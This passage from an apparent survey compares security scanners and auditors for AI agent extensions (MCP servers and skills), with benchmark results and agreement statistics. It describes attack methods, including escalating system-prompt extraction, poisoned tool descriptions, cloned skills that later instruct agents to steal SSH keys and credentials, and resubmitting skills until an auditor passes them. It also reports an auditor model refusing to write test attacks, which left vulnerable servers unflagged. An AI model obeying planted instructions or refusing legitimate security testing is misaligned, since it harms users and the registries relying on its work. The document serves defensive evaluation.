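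The playbooks also set out how the module should escalate. To extract an agent's hidden system prompt, it asks directly, then poses as an auditor, then requests the text in an encoded form, moving on only after a refusal. For some attacks, the operator plants a canary, a marker that should appear in the agent's reply only if the attack has worked. The program can check for the marker without relying on a model to judge the reply. Unauthorised access to another user's data is harder to confirm, because the tester has to know what the requesting user was entitled to see.

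Once the module confirms one case of a given type, it stops looking for that type. This is enough for a yes-or-no answer, but it makes the number of findings a poor measure of how bad an agent is.

SkillProbe can be steered in a different way. Each phase is a skill with written instructions, so an operator can change what the agents look for by editing those instructions, without changing the program. This is convenient, but two organisations that use SkillProbe may run quite different audits.

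### mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard on 120 servers

In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested two scanners on 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each of 12 classes of attack. The scanners were mcp-scan, from Invariant Labs, and AI-Infra-Guard, using GPT-4o. A detection counted only if the scanner identified the attack itself, not an unrelated problem.

mcp-scan found four servers, all with poisoned tool descriptions. It concentrates on those descriptions and on how information flows between tools, so it never examined most of the places where the attacks were hidden. AI-Infra-Guard did much better, but its results varied by class:

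| Location of the attack | Servers found by AI-Infra-Guard, of 10 |
|---|---|
| Start-up code | 10 |
| Code behind data resources | 10 |
| Code behind prompt templates | 10 |
| Launch and connection settings | 8 |
| Code behind tools | 7 |
| Output of data resources | 7 |
| Descriptions of prompt templates | 5 |
| Descriptions of tools | 4 |
| Output of tools | 2 |
| Server name and description | 0 |
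| Descriptions of data resources | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues also list the remaining class, the output of prompt templates, among the scanner's weaker results. AI-Infra-Guard was good at finding malicious code but bad at recognising misleading text, even though language models are usually chosen for their ability to understand text. A false server name is hard to recognise from the package alone. To catch the attack in the study that relies on the name "official-paypal-server", the auditor would need to know which server PayPal really runs. The scanner checked for nine categories of risk at the time, so it may also have missed some attacks because its threat list did not cover them. The test cannot separate gaps in the list from weaknesses in GPT-4o.

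A program assembled the 120 servers from a small stock of parts, which included only five malicious launch commands and seven pieces of malicious start-up code. Ten detections in one class may therefore be repeated detections of the same few attacks. None of the servers was benign, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 120 out of 120.

mcp-scan had to launch a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code could run before the scan. AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50 to scan each server, and its verdicts varied between runs.

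Both products have changed since these results. Invariant Labs became part of Snyk, whose Agent Scan has succeeded mcp-scan and covers skills as well as MCP servers. Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026) lists version 0.5.4 in May 2026 and notes that the analysis sends tool descriptions to Snyk's servers. AI-Infra-Guard has added its skill scanner, and the models in its 2026 tests are far newer than GPT-4o. The 2025 scores are a poor guide to how either product performs today, but the test still shows how much a scanner can miss when it reads only part of an extension.

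### VIPER-MCP and two other scanners

VIPER-MCP looks for MCP server vulnerabilities that let text from an attacker reach a dangerous operation without a safety check. The operation may be running a command, fetching a web address or opening a file.

VIPER-MCP first uses a code analyser to trace possible routes from a tool's inputs to dangerous operations and to identify which tool each route belongs to. A language model then writes requests that should lead an agent to use that tool with a hostile input. VIPER-MCP sends the requests to an agent connected to a monitored copy of the server, scores how close each one came to reaching the dangerous operation, and revises the best. It reports a vulnerability only after detecting a real effect.

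Sun and colleagues compared it with two other scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 benign ones, using GPT-5.4 in all three. MCPSafetyScanner has three agents, called Hacker, Auditor and Supervisor, that probe a live server. Cisco's scanner checks tool descriptions and server metadata, and Sun and colleagues switched on its LLM judge for the test.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged, of 130 | Benign servers flagged, of 130 | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
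|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 56 | 63.8% | 43.1% |
| Cisco's scanner | 35 | 32 | 73.1% | 24.6% |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 0 | 7.7% | 0% |

MCPSafetyScanner flagged more of the benign servers than of the vulnerable ones, and Cisco's scanner flagged nearly equal numbers of each. Their d′ values were −0.18 and 0.07, so neither could tell the two groups apart.

Sun and colleagues attribute the false alarms to both scanners treating powerful tools as unsafe. MCPSafetyScanner often took an ordinary ability, such as file access, as evidence of compromise. Cisco's judge reasoned from descriptions, so it labelled tools unsafe for having broad capabilities. The scanners also missed vulnerabilities. MCPSafetyScanner had no guidance from the code and often failed to reach the vulnerable part of a server, while Cisco's scanner could not detect flaws in the code from the descriptions it read.

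The comparison favours VIPER-MCP in two ways. First, it tests for the type of vulnerability VIPER-MCP was built to find. Sun and colleagues do not count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to perform a powerful operation, so under their rules even a justified warning about excessive authority is a false alarm. Second, VIPER-MCP had discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers, so those 67 could not include flaws it cannot detect. The other 63 came from public records. If VIPER-MCP found all 67 again, its ten misses were all among the 63, a miss rate of about 16%. That is still far below the overall miss rates of the systems it was compared with.

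None of the three scanners tested for malicious developers here. The vulnerable servers could all have had honest developers, and a server written to steal data could pass VIPER-MCP's test if outsiders could not exploit it.

This kind of auditor can also fail because its model refuses to write attacks. When Sun and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write and score VIPER-MCP's test requests, such refusals meant that the tool triggered vulnerabilities in at most 2 of the 130 servers. With GPT-5.4-mini in the same roles, it triggered vulnerabilities in 83 to 88. An operator who mistook Haiku's refusals for clean results would have approved almost every vulnerable server.

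### Four auditors and five malicious skills

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, gave the same five malicious skills to several auditors. Four of these use language models, agents or other machine learning, and their verdicts differed completely:

| Auditor | How it works, according to Liu and colleagues | Malicious skills flagged, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Red Teaming | Probes AI applications with hostile inputs | 5 |
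| Cisco's scanner with GPT-4.1 | Combines patterns, data-flow analysis and an LLM judge | 0 |
| Mondoo's SkillCheck | Combines pattern matching with a trained classifier | 0 |
| SkillProbe | Divides the audit among several agents | 0 |

Snyk's tool clearly did best on these skills, but the test included no benign skills, so its false-positive rate is unknown. Each auditor gave all five skills the same verdict. The skills shared a purpose and came from one research team, so the comparison is closer to one test case than to five.

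The division between static and agentic tools does not fully explain the results either. Neither SkillProbe, which is agentic, nor Cisco's scanner without its language model flagged any of the five skills. A different product, Repello AI's SkillCheck, flagged all five but rated them low risk. SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox that runs a skill and records what happens, rated all five malicious. Liu and colleagues say its language-model component may have contributed to its success.

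They suggest that the language-model auditors may have disagreed because each product steers its model differently. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the products also differ in their models, evidence and thresholds. In SkillProbe's own tests, changing the model could raise the share of conditional verdicts from 5% to 45%, so its result here might have been different with another model.

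### Whether anyone has varied steering alone

None of these studies tests how changing only an auditor's instructions, with the same model, tools and evidence, affects its verdicts on malicious and benign extensions. The SkillTrustBench comparison instead fixes the instructions and changes the model. Zhao and colleagues changed only a system prompt, which had a large effect, but it was the prompt of the agent under attack, not of an auditor.

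VIPER-MCP's ablation tests, which remove one part of a system at a time, come closest. Sun and colleagues kept the same models, agent and testing budget throughout:

| Version of VIPER-MCP | Vulnerable servers missed, of 130 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 10 |
| Without the analysis linking each flaw to a tool | 45 |
| With the next request to revise chosen at random | 53 |
| With one revision strategy in place of two | 44 |

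The link between a flaw and a tool gives the auditor a target. Without it, the model often targeted the wrong tool or wrote requests too vague to reach the flaw. Choosing which request to revise also steers the auditor, because it determines where the auditor uses its remaining attempts. Both clearly matter when an auditor has to trigger a known type of flaw.

Even so, removing the link takes away evidence as well as direction, because the model no longer knows where the flaw is. The ablation tests also used only vulnerable servers, so they don't measure false-positive rates. To find out whether a longer threat list catches more malicious skills or only flags more skills of every kind, a registry would have to run one auditor with each list on the same malicious and benign skills. It would need several runs per list, because an agentic auditor may explore the same skill differently each time.

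## How agreement between tools is measured, and how low it is

Prompts, evidence and exploration all affect an auditor's verdict, so two auditors may well disagree about the same extension. Measuring how often they disagree requires only their verdicts, but the same two tools can appear to agree closely by one common measure and poorly by another. A published figure is hard to interpret without the counts behind it.

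### Raw agreement, Jaccard overlap and Cohen's kappa

The ClawHub snapshot of 67,453 skills includes results from VirusTotal's antivirus engines and from the registry's static rules. Koc and colleagues count a skill as flagged if a scanner's status for it is suspicious or malicious. Their counts for these two scanners give this table:

| | Static rules flag | Static rules don't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
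| VirusTotal flags | 586 | 4,639 | 5,225 |
| VirusTotal doesn't flag | 3,848 | 58,380 | 62,228 |
| Total | 4,434 | 63,019 | 67,453 |

Raw agreement is the share of skills that both scanners flag or both pass. Here it is (586 + 58,380) / 67,453, or 87.4%.

Jaccard overlap is the number of skills that both scanners flag divided by the number that at least one flags, so it ignores skills that neither flags. Here it is 586 / (586 + 4,639 + 3,848), or 0.065. Both scanners flag only about one in fifteen of the skills that at least one flags.

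Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that two unrelated scanners would reach by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is raw agreement, here 87.42%, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. VirusTotal flags 7.7% of skills and the static rules flag 6.6%. If the flags were unrelated, both scanners would flag 0.5% of skills and both would pass 86.2%, so Pe is 86.7%. Kappa is then (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670), or 0.054. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

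The 87.4% agreement is misleading because 99% of the matching results are skills that neither scanner flagged. A scanner that never flagged anything would agree with VirusTotal on 92.3% of skills, more than the static rules do. The two scanners' flags are only weakly related, with 586 shared flags compared with about 343 expected by chance.

Koc and colleagues use "raw agreement" to mean Jaccard overlap, so their statement that raw agreement never exceeds 0.104 for any two scanners is consistent with the 87.4% here.

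Jaccard overlap is misleading when flags are very common. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and found that existing scanners report 96.89% of servers as risky. If two scanners each flagged 97% of servers independently at random, their Jaccard overlap would be 0.94, but their kappa would be 0 because neither scanner's flags would help predict the other's. Chen and colleagues found clear inconsistency between scanners, which a high Jaccard overlap could easily have hidden.

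### Unequal flag rates put a ceiling on kappa

SkillSpector flags 32,856 skills in the snapshot, about six times as many as VirusTotal's 5,225. The two scanners therefore can't reach a kappa of 1, which would require them to flag exactly the same skills. Their agreement would be highest if SkillSpector flagged every skill that VirusTotal flags. Both would then flag 5,225 skills and both would pass 34,597, for a raw agreement of 59.0%. Chance agreement at these flag rates is 51.1%, so the maximum kappa is about 0.16, compared with an observed value of 0.045.

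The same calculation for all three pairs gives:

| Pair | Flagged by both | Expected by chance | Raw agreement | Jaccard | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static rules | 586 | 343 | 87.4% | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.91 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 53.3% | 0.094 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 55.1% | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.14 |

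All three kappas are close to zero, but for different reasons. VirusTotal and the static rules flag similar numbers of skills, so their kappa could have been as high as 0.91. It is low because they flag different skills. This pair has by far the highest raw agreement, but its flags match least once the flag rates are taken into account. The static rules and SkillSpector reach 59% of the highest kappa that their flag rates allow. SkillSpector flags 79% of the skills that the static rules flag, probably in part because its own first pass also searches code for dangerous calls.

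A low kappa still reflects real disagreement even when its ceiling is low, because a scanner that flags half the registry and one that flags 8% of it disagree about how many skills deserve a flag. The ceiling shows how much of the disagreement comes from the number of flags and how much from the choice of skills. A more direct test would be to raise SkillSpector's threshold until it flagged about 5,000 skills and then recalculate kappa. This would probably remove many flags on skills that ClawScan rates clean, since SkillSpector's scores average 22.1 for those skills and 59.3 for the ones ClawScan rates suspicious. Koc and colleagues publish the scores with the dataset but report kappa only for the scanners' own statuses.

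*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that a rule engine that monitors running agents flagged every session, hostile or harmless, because its default rules react to the agent program's ordinary behaviour. Cisco's MCP scanner, tested on sessions with tampered servers, flagged about 16% of the hostile ones and 16% of the harmless ones. If both tools judged the same sessions, their kappa would be exactly 0 whichever sessions Cisco's scanner flagged, because a tool that flags everything agrees with any other tool exactly as often as chance predicts.

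### Near-unanimous judges with a kappa near zero

Kappa can also be close to zero when raters agree almost completely. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five language models label 6,675 prompts from eight collections of malicious-code requests. Each model decided whether a prompt asked for working code or for knowledge. These were prompts, not agent extensions, but kappa is calculated the same way for both.

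The study has five judges, so it uses Fleiss' kappa, which has the same formula as Cohen's. Po is the share of judge pairs that agree on a prompt, averaged over all prompts, and Pe is calculated from the judges' pooled votes.

In RedCode, one of the collections, all five judges answered "code" for 100 of the 160 prompts, and four of the five did for the other 60. In a four-to-one split, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so the observed agreement, Po, is (100 × 1 + 60 × 0.6) / 160, or 0.85. "Code" received 740 of the 800 votes, or 92.5%, so the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.925² + 0.075², or 0.861. Kappa is therefore −0.08, even though the majority chose the same label for every prompt.

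Kappa is slightly negative because the 60 dissenting votes fell on 60 different prompts, whereas judges who dissented at random would sometimes have dissented on the same prompt. On another collection, MalwareBench, 98.9% of pairs agreed and kappa was −0.006.

Kappa can be low even when judges almost always agree, if the items are nearly all of one kind. The same five judges agreed on 97.5% of pairs in RMCBench, but their kappa was −0.012. On a collection called harmful_behaviors, they agreed on 96.3% of pairs and had a kappa of 0.910. That collection contains many prompts of each kind, while the majority label was "code" for all 473 RMCBench prompts. Kappa measures whether raters distinguish the same items from the rest, which they can't do when a collection has only one kind of item.

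Young and Moody trace this effect, which statisticians call the kappa paradox, to work by Feinstein and Cicchetti. They recommend using mean pairwise agreement to measure reliability for the four collections where it occurs. Kappa can also be undefined. When Young and Moody compared their panel with an earlier one that shared no judges with it, both panels had labelled every prompt in two collections "code". Chance agreement was therefore 100%, which makes the kappa formula divide zero by zero.

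In small tests of skill auditors, a single verdict can change kappa drastically. In the SkillProbe test on 20 popular skills, GPT-5.2-Codex and Nex-N1.1 each gave a "conditional" verdict to only one skill, and it was the same skill. If "conditional" counts as a flag, their kappa is 1. If one of them had passed that skill, raw agreement would have fallen only to 95%, but kappa would have fallen to 0.

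However, rare flags alone don't make kappa low. If two auditors each flag 30 skills in a registry of 10,000, and 15 of those skills are the same, raw agreement is 99.7%, Jaccard overlap is 0.33 and kappa is 0.50. That kappa fairly reflects that the auditors share half their flags.

### When another statistic is preferable

Kappa is near zero for both RedCode's judges and ClawHub's scanners. The judges agree 85.0% of the time when chance predicts 86.1%, and VirusTotal and the static rules agree 87.4% of the time when chance predicts 86.7%. The paradox explains RedCode's low kappa, since the common label is the result that matters there and the scattered dissents are probably noise. ClawHub's low kappa reflects a real lack of agreement, because scanners are run to find the rare label and their flags hardly coincide.

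Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, avoids the paradox by estimating chance agreement in a different way. It keeps kappa's formula, but for two labels it uses

Pe = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of items that receive one of the labels. This value never exceeds 0.5, and it approaches 0 as the labels become more lopsided. AC1 is 0.83 for RedCode's judges, which describes their near-unanimity much better than −0.08 does.

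AC1 is 0.85 for VirusTotal and the static rules, even though they share only one in fifteen of their combined flags. It is a poor measure of whether two scanners flag the same skills, because the thousands of skills that both pass count fully as agreement. AC1 is better than kappa when almost every item belongs to one category and the aim is to measure agreement on that category. For example, a registry could use it to check whether its reviewers consistently approve a set of skills already known to be harmless.

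Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of auditors, even when some results are missing. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. VirusTotal has no usable result for 1,813 skills in the ClawHub snapshot, and Koc and colleagues count these as not flagged. Alpha could leave out those results and still use the other scanners' results for the same skills. Too few results are missing to explain such low agreement here, but missing results could matter in a registry with a long scanning queue. Alpha doesn't solve the paradox, since its value for RedCode is also about −0.08.

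Weighted kappa suits ordered labels because it counts a disagreement between "clean" and "malicious" more than one between "clean" and "suspicious". The ClawHub figures treat "suspicious" and "malicious" as the same result, which hides any disagreement over severity. Weighted kappa would count that disagreement, but the analyst has to choose the weights and should publish them. The labels must also lie on a single scale, which is doubtful for ClawHub's verdicts because "malicious" can mean either a credential thief or a stealth browser that breaks the registry's content rules.

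When two scanners give yes-or-no results, it is safest to publish the four counts, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them but can't recover the counts from a kappa alone.

### Which scanners flag which ClawHub skills

In the snapshot, 35,600 skills (52.8%) have a flag from at least one of the three scanners. Of these, 29,153 (81.9%) have a flag from exactly one scanner, and only 468 have flags from all three. Much of the 81.9%, which Koc and colleagues present as striking evidence of disagreement, follows from how often each scanner flags skills. If the scanners flagged skills independently at their actual rates, about 87% of the flagged skills would have a flag from only one. The scanners therefore agree slightly more than they would by chance, and all three flag the same skill almost three times as often.

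SkillSpector accounts for 26,527 of the 29,153 cases that only one scanner flagged. About 81% of its flags have no support from the other two scanners, compared with 35% for VirusTotal and 18% for the static rules, whose flags often coincide with SkillSpector's partly because SkillSpector flags so much. A registry that acted only when two scanners agreed would therefore discard mainly SkillSpector's warnings about excessive authority and poor disclosure.

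The pattern looks more orderly when the skills are grouped by ClawScan's verdict:

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flags | Static rules flag | SkillSpector flags | No scanner flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Of the suspicious skills, 56.3% are flagged by SkillSpector and no other scanner. VirusTotal flags 150 of the 206 malicious skills, the static rules add only four more, and SkillSpector adds another two. The static rules flag suspicious and malicious skills at nearly the same rate, so they don't help distinguish the two groups.

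The groups match the split between known malware and agentic risk, but this may be partly because ClawScan had read the scanners' reports.

SkillSpector's 6.8% is uncertain because a missing result counts as not flagged, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from skills that SkillSpector never assessed. Koc and colleagues write that most malicious skills fall outside its "resolved semantic-advisory surface", which suggests that it may have returned no usable result for many of them. SkillSpector has no resolved result for 1,247 skills, enough to include all 192 malicious skills it did not flag.

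Xiong and Zhang avoided that problem in their study of a later ClawHub snapshot by comparing only skills for which all three scanners had a usable result. Their scanners were VirusTotal, a static analyser and one based on a language model. The three failed to agree on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38%, compared with 52% in the earlier snapshot. The two studies include different scanners with different flag rates, so the lower figure doesn't mean that ClawHub's scanners became more consistent. Xiong and Zhang caution that low overlap is ambiguous and doesn't show that scanners complement each other. Holzbauer and colleagues, who compared overlap between skill scanners, treat the results as alerts rather than labels because each scanner relies on its own rules and assumptions.

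A reviewer with little time might read only the skills that a scanner ranks as worst. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* compared the five worst-ranked skills from each of eight scanners. These eight lists had 40 places, which went to 35 different skills, and only four skills appeared on more than one list. Three of those four come from the same author and share much of their code, so the real overlap is even smaller. The scanners ran only their static checks, so the benchmark doesn't show whether their language-model features would have made the rankings more similar.

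### ToFu and five other analysers on 273 MCP servers

Comparisons on MCP servers show more agreement, though still not much. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested its own analyser, also called ToFu, and five others on 273 servers. ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that runs software on many unusual inputs to find faults. It uses a language model to read each tool's description, choose suitable security checks and write the first inputs. If a tool is described as reading only files in a workspace, for example, ToFu tries to make it read files elsewhere. Fixed checks that don't use a model then determine whether the attempt succeeded.

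The other five work quite differently:

- ToolFuzz has an agent use the tools and looks for crashes and wrong answers.
- VIPER-MCP gives two results: possible flaws from its code analysis, and exploits that its agent confirmed.
- Cisco's scanner applies pattern rules and an LLM judge to tool descriptions, and compares each function's behaviour with its documentation.
- CodeQL is a general code analyser that searches for known kinds of vulnerability.
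- Claude Sonnet 5, a general language model from Anthropic, reviews each tool once and gives a verdict.

The published counts are enough to calculate each analyser's agreement with ToFu, which flagged 118 servers:

| Analyser | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu | Jaccard with ToFu | Kappa with ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 119 | 71 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
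| VIPER-MCP, possible flaws | 48 | 36 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CodeQL | 95 | 56 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Cisco's scanner | 46 | 23 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed exploits | 11 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With only 273 servers, each kappa is uncertain by roughly 0.12 either way, so the order of the top four is unreliable. Cisco's scanner and ToFu flagged 23 of the same servers, and about 20 would be expected by chance. VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed so few exploits that its kappa with ToFu could not have exceeded about 0.10.

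The comparison isn't entirely even. ToFu flagged 147 servers, and a manual check reduced these to 118, but the other analysers' counts are unchecked. The sample of 273 also includes only servers on which ToFu could get at least one tool to work, so ToFu might share fewer flags with static analysers on a broader sample.

Ananto and colleagues examined ten servers in detail to find out why the analysers disagree. They sometimes disagree because they check for different things. On a server for Google Workspace, CodeQL raised 59 alerts and Cisco's scanner raised five, while the other four analysers found nothing. CodeQL flagged issues such as sensitive values written to logs. Cisco's pattern rules match words that describe a capability, such as the name of a tool for sending Gmail messages, whether or not anyone could misuse that capability.

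Other disagreements arise because tools require different amounts of proof before flagging a flaw. On a server called directus-mcp, VIPER-MCP's code analysis found that a caller could make the server fetch any address the caller chose. Its agent then tested this with a harmless public address and did not confirm the flaw. ToFu tested hostile addresses and reported it.

The analysers can also disagree about whether a powerful tool's intended behaviour counts as a vulnerability. One server runs AppleScript, a language for automating Macs, on request. VIPER-MCP's agent used it to print the system's password file, and VIPER-MCP's judge counted this as an exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because the tool's stated purpose is to run the caller's code. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't flag the tool either.

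Finally, a pass may mean that the analyser couldn't test the server. ToFu called all 123 tools on a server for Sitecore, a website management system, but only one call succeeded because the rest required a login. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged seven of those tools by reading the code. Overall, ToFu did not flag 88 servers that at least one other analyser did. In about 63% of such cases, according to Ananto and colleagues, ToFu never reached the tools' own logic. Reporting these cases as "not tested" would have removed a large part of the apparent disagreement.

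Counting whole servers also hides disagreement. ToFu and CodeQL both flag MCP-Facebook, so it counts as a shared server, but ToFu reports faults in how the tools handle hostile inputs, while most of CodeQL's alerts are not about tool inputs. On paper-search-mcp, ToFu, CodeQL, ToolFuzz, Claude Sonnet 5 and VIPER-MCP's code analysis all report the same flaw, which lets a caller reach files outside the intended folder. The two servers count equally in the overlap figures. Agreement on individual findings must therefore be lower than agreement on servers, perhaps much lower.

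### Five tools and 38 kinds of threat

Tools can't agree about a threat that only one of them looks for. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, divide threats to MCP systems into 38 categories and list which ones five security tools cover:

| Tool | Type | Categories covered, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's scanner | Scanner | 4 |
| mcp-scan | Scanner with a runtime mode | 4 |
| Akto's proxy | Filters live traffic | 4 |
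| Promptfoo's proxy | Monitors live traffic | 3 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Scanner | 2 |

Shen and colleagues write that the five tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 categories, but the rows of their table contain only ten different categories. The categories that no tool covers include indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent retrieves, and an agent's gradual drift from its original goal.

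Two of the five tools are proxies, which control traffic between an agent and its servers but don't vet extensions before installation. The other three together cover eight categories, only two of which appear in more than one tool's row. mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard have no categories in common.

The ratings probably understate what the tools can detect. Shen and colleagues report no test runs to support them, and they credit AI-Infra-Guard only with detecting command injection and sandbox escape (code breaking out of its restricted environment). But in the 2025 test on 120 malicious servers, AI-Infra-Guard detected four of the ten servers with poisoned tool descriptions, and its current rules also cover credential theft. A list of categories helps predict where two scanners are bound to disagree only if someone has checked it against what the scanners find.

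## Whether one auditor repeats its own verdict

Repeatability is whether an auditor gives the same verdict each time it checks an unchanged extension. If it gives different answers to the same question about the same skill, at least one is wrong, so low repeatability reveals errors even without human labels. Two different tools, by contrast, can disagree about a skill and both be right.

### Four reasons for a changed verdict

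When an auditor's verdict on a skill differs from last week's, the skill, the auditor or the model behind the auditor may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026) describes a case in which the skills changed. The security firm Zenity Labs found that attackers had cloned skills on the Skills.sh marketplace and published the copies under similar names. At first the copies did nothing malicious. After they had gained installs, the attackers added instructions telling agents to collect and send away SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million total installs, though not necessarily that many users. An auditor that passed the early versions and flagged the later ones would have been right both times.

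Remote MCP servers can change even faster. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a survey of 640 servers on the public internet, reports a churn rate of 41.6% over three days and warns that its findings about particular servers may no longer replicate.

Updating an auditor's rules or prompt can also change its verdicts. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors of malicious skills and then revised the prompts of one, skill-vetter. The revision raised skill-vetter's mean F1 in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points, so it must have changed many verdicts.

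If a registry uses a hosted model, the provider may replace or adjust it without the registry noticing. The closest evidence on how much this matters comes from switching models deliberately. On MalWild, a set of skills collected from public registries, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6. The researchers also turned off Qwen's written reasoning for this detector, so the model was not the only difference. An ordinary update would probably have a much smaller effect than a switch to another company's model.

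The last possibility is that nothing changed and the model answered differently by chance. Of the four, only this one is a failure of repeatability.

A registry can tell these causes apart if it stores each verdict with the skill's hash, the auditor and prompt versions, and the exact model name. For fixed rules, such records are enough to reproduce a verdict. Yang and colleagues rebuilt ClawHub's static rule engine from its source code, ran it on six skills whose hashes matched the registry's copies, and got the same decisions and supporting findings for all six. A registry can't inspect a hosted model this way, but it can audit the same set of unchanged skills every day. If many verdicts change at once while the auditor and prompt stay the same, the provider has probably changed the model.

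### How often two runs disagree

Suppose an auditor flags a particular skill with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent. Both runs flag the skill with probability p², and both pass it with probability (1 − p)². The probability that they disagree is therefore

2p(1 − p)

If an auditor has probability p = 0.8 of flagging a skill on each run, two independent runs both flag it 64% of the time, both pass it 4% of the time, and give different verdicts 32% of the time. At p = 0.95, the verdicts still differ in 9.5% of pairs. Disagreement is highest at p = 0.5, where half of all pairs differ.

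The more times an auditor is run on a skill, the more likely its verdict is to change at least once. If each run independently flags the skill with probability p, the probability that n runs are not unanimous is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.8, this is 32% with two runs, 48% with three and 67% with five. Studies that used different numbers of runs can therefore be compared by the share of pairs of runs that disagree, but not by the share of skills whose verdict changed. With three runs and a yes-or-no verdict, any skill without a unanimous result has a two-to-one split, so two of its three pairs disagree. The share of pairs that disagree is then two thirds of the share of skills whose verdict changed.

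If two runs disagree on a share D of skills, their average error rate is at least D/2, because one of the two verdicts on each of those skills must be wrong.

An attacker can exploit random variation in an auditor's verdicts by resubmitting a malicious skill until it passes. A skill that the auditor flags with probability 0.8 has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. A registry could refuse to audit the same hash twice, but the attacker could get a new hash by adding a space to the file.

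### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. It computes a score zᵢ for each possible token i, and the probability of choosing that token is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the model always chooses the token with the highest score, so in principle the same input should always give the same output.

In practice, the scores can vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server that handles many users groups their requests into batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Yang and colleagues name numerical effects and this kind of dynamic batching as reasons why verdicts change at temperature zero. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which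 one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

An agentic auditor is more likely to vary between runs because it makes many choices in a row. One different search term can lead it to open a different file, which changes the evidence for every later step. If each of 20 steps had a 1% chance of going differently, two runs would have about an 18% chance of diverging. Not every divergence would change the verdict. Websites and live servers can also return different results to the two runs.

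Ananto and colleagues compared ToFu with other analysers of MCP servers. They note that the choices made by VIPER-MCP's agent stage vary between runs, even at temperature zero. In their example, the agent did not confirm a flaw that VIPER-MCP's own code analysis had found in a server, though another run might have confirmed it.

Randomness outside the model can also change an auditor's findings. Ananto and colleagues ran ToFu three times with saved model responses, so only its random search for faults could differ. The runs found similar totals of 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, but only 342 bugs appeared in all three, and the Jaccard overlap between pairs of runs was 0.75 to 0.81.

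### Repeat runs of skill auditors

The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran each detector three times with Qwen3.6. Two detectors changed their verdicts across runs on 57.4% and 64.3% of the 129 skills in MalWild (74 and 83 skills). Pairs of runs therefore disagreed on average on about 38% and 43% of skills, not far below the 50% expected from coin tosses. The two detectors' average error rates on MalWild were at least 19% and 21%.

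MalWild is an unusually hard test, however. It has 95 malicious skills and 34 benign ones, and the original dataset had labelled all 34 benign skills as malicious before Yang and colleagues reviewed them. Almost every benign skill therefore looks suspicious. The same detectors would probably be much more consistent on an ordinary registry, which has many plainly harmless skills. The study also kept each detector's default temperature, which may not be zero.

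Yang and colleagues cite another report in which Cisco's skill-scanner, run five times at temperature zero, changed its verdict on 14% of skills. If the verdicts on each of those skills split four to one, pairs of runs would disagree on 5.6% of all skills. If they split three to two, pairs would disagree on 8.4%. Either rate is much better than the MalWild results, but the two tests differ in more than temperature, so the gap doesn't show how much temperature matters.

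A benchmark score can look steady even when individual verdicts change between runs. At 38% disagreement, two runs on MalWild would give different verdicts on about 49 skills. But if the changes are independent, many cancel out, and the number of skills flagged has a standard deviation of only about five. Someone comparing totals might conclude that the auditor was reliable, even though the publisher of a borderline skill could get a different verdict each time.

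### Repeat runs of bug-finding agents

Researchers have also repeated audits on a related task, searching ordinary code for vulnerabilities with agents. *Mjolnir* (2026) audits firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. Its five runs reported 25 distinct issues, of which 3 appeared in every run and 16 in only one. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran its agent ten times on one version of Pillow, a Python image library, and each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. The findings covered 243 locations in the code, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs.

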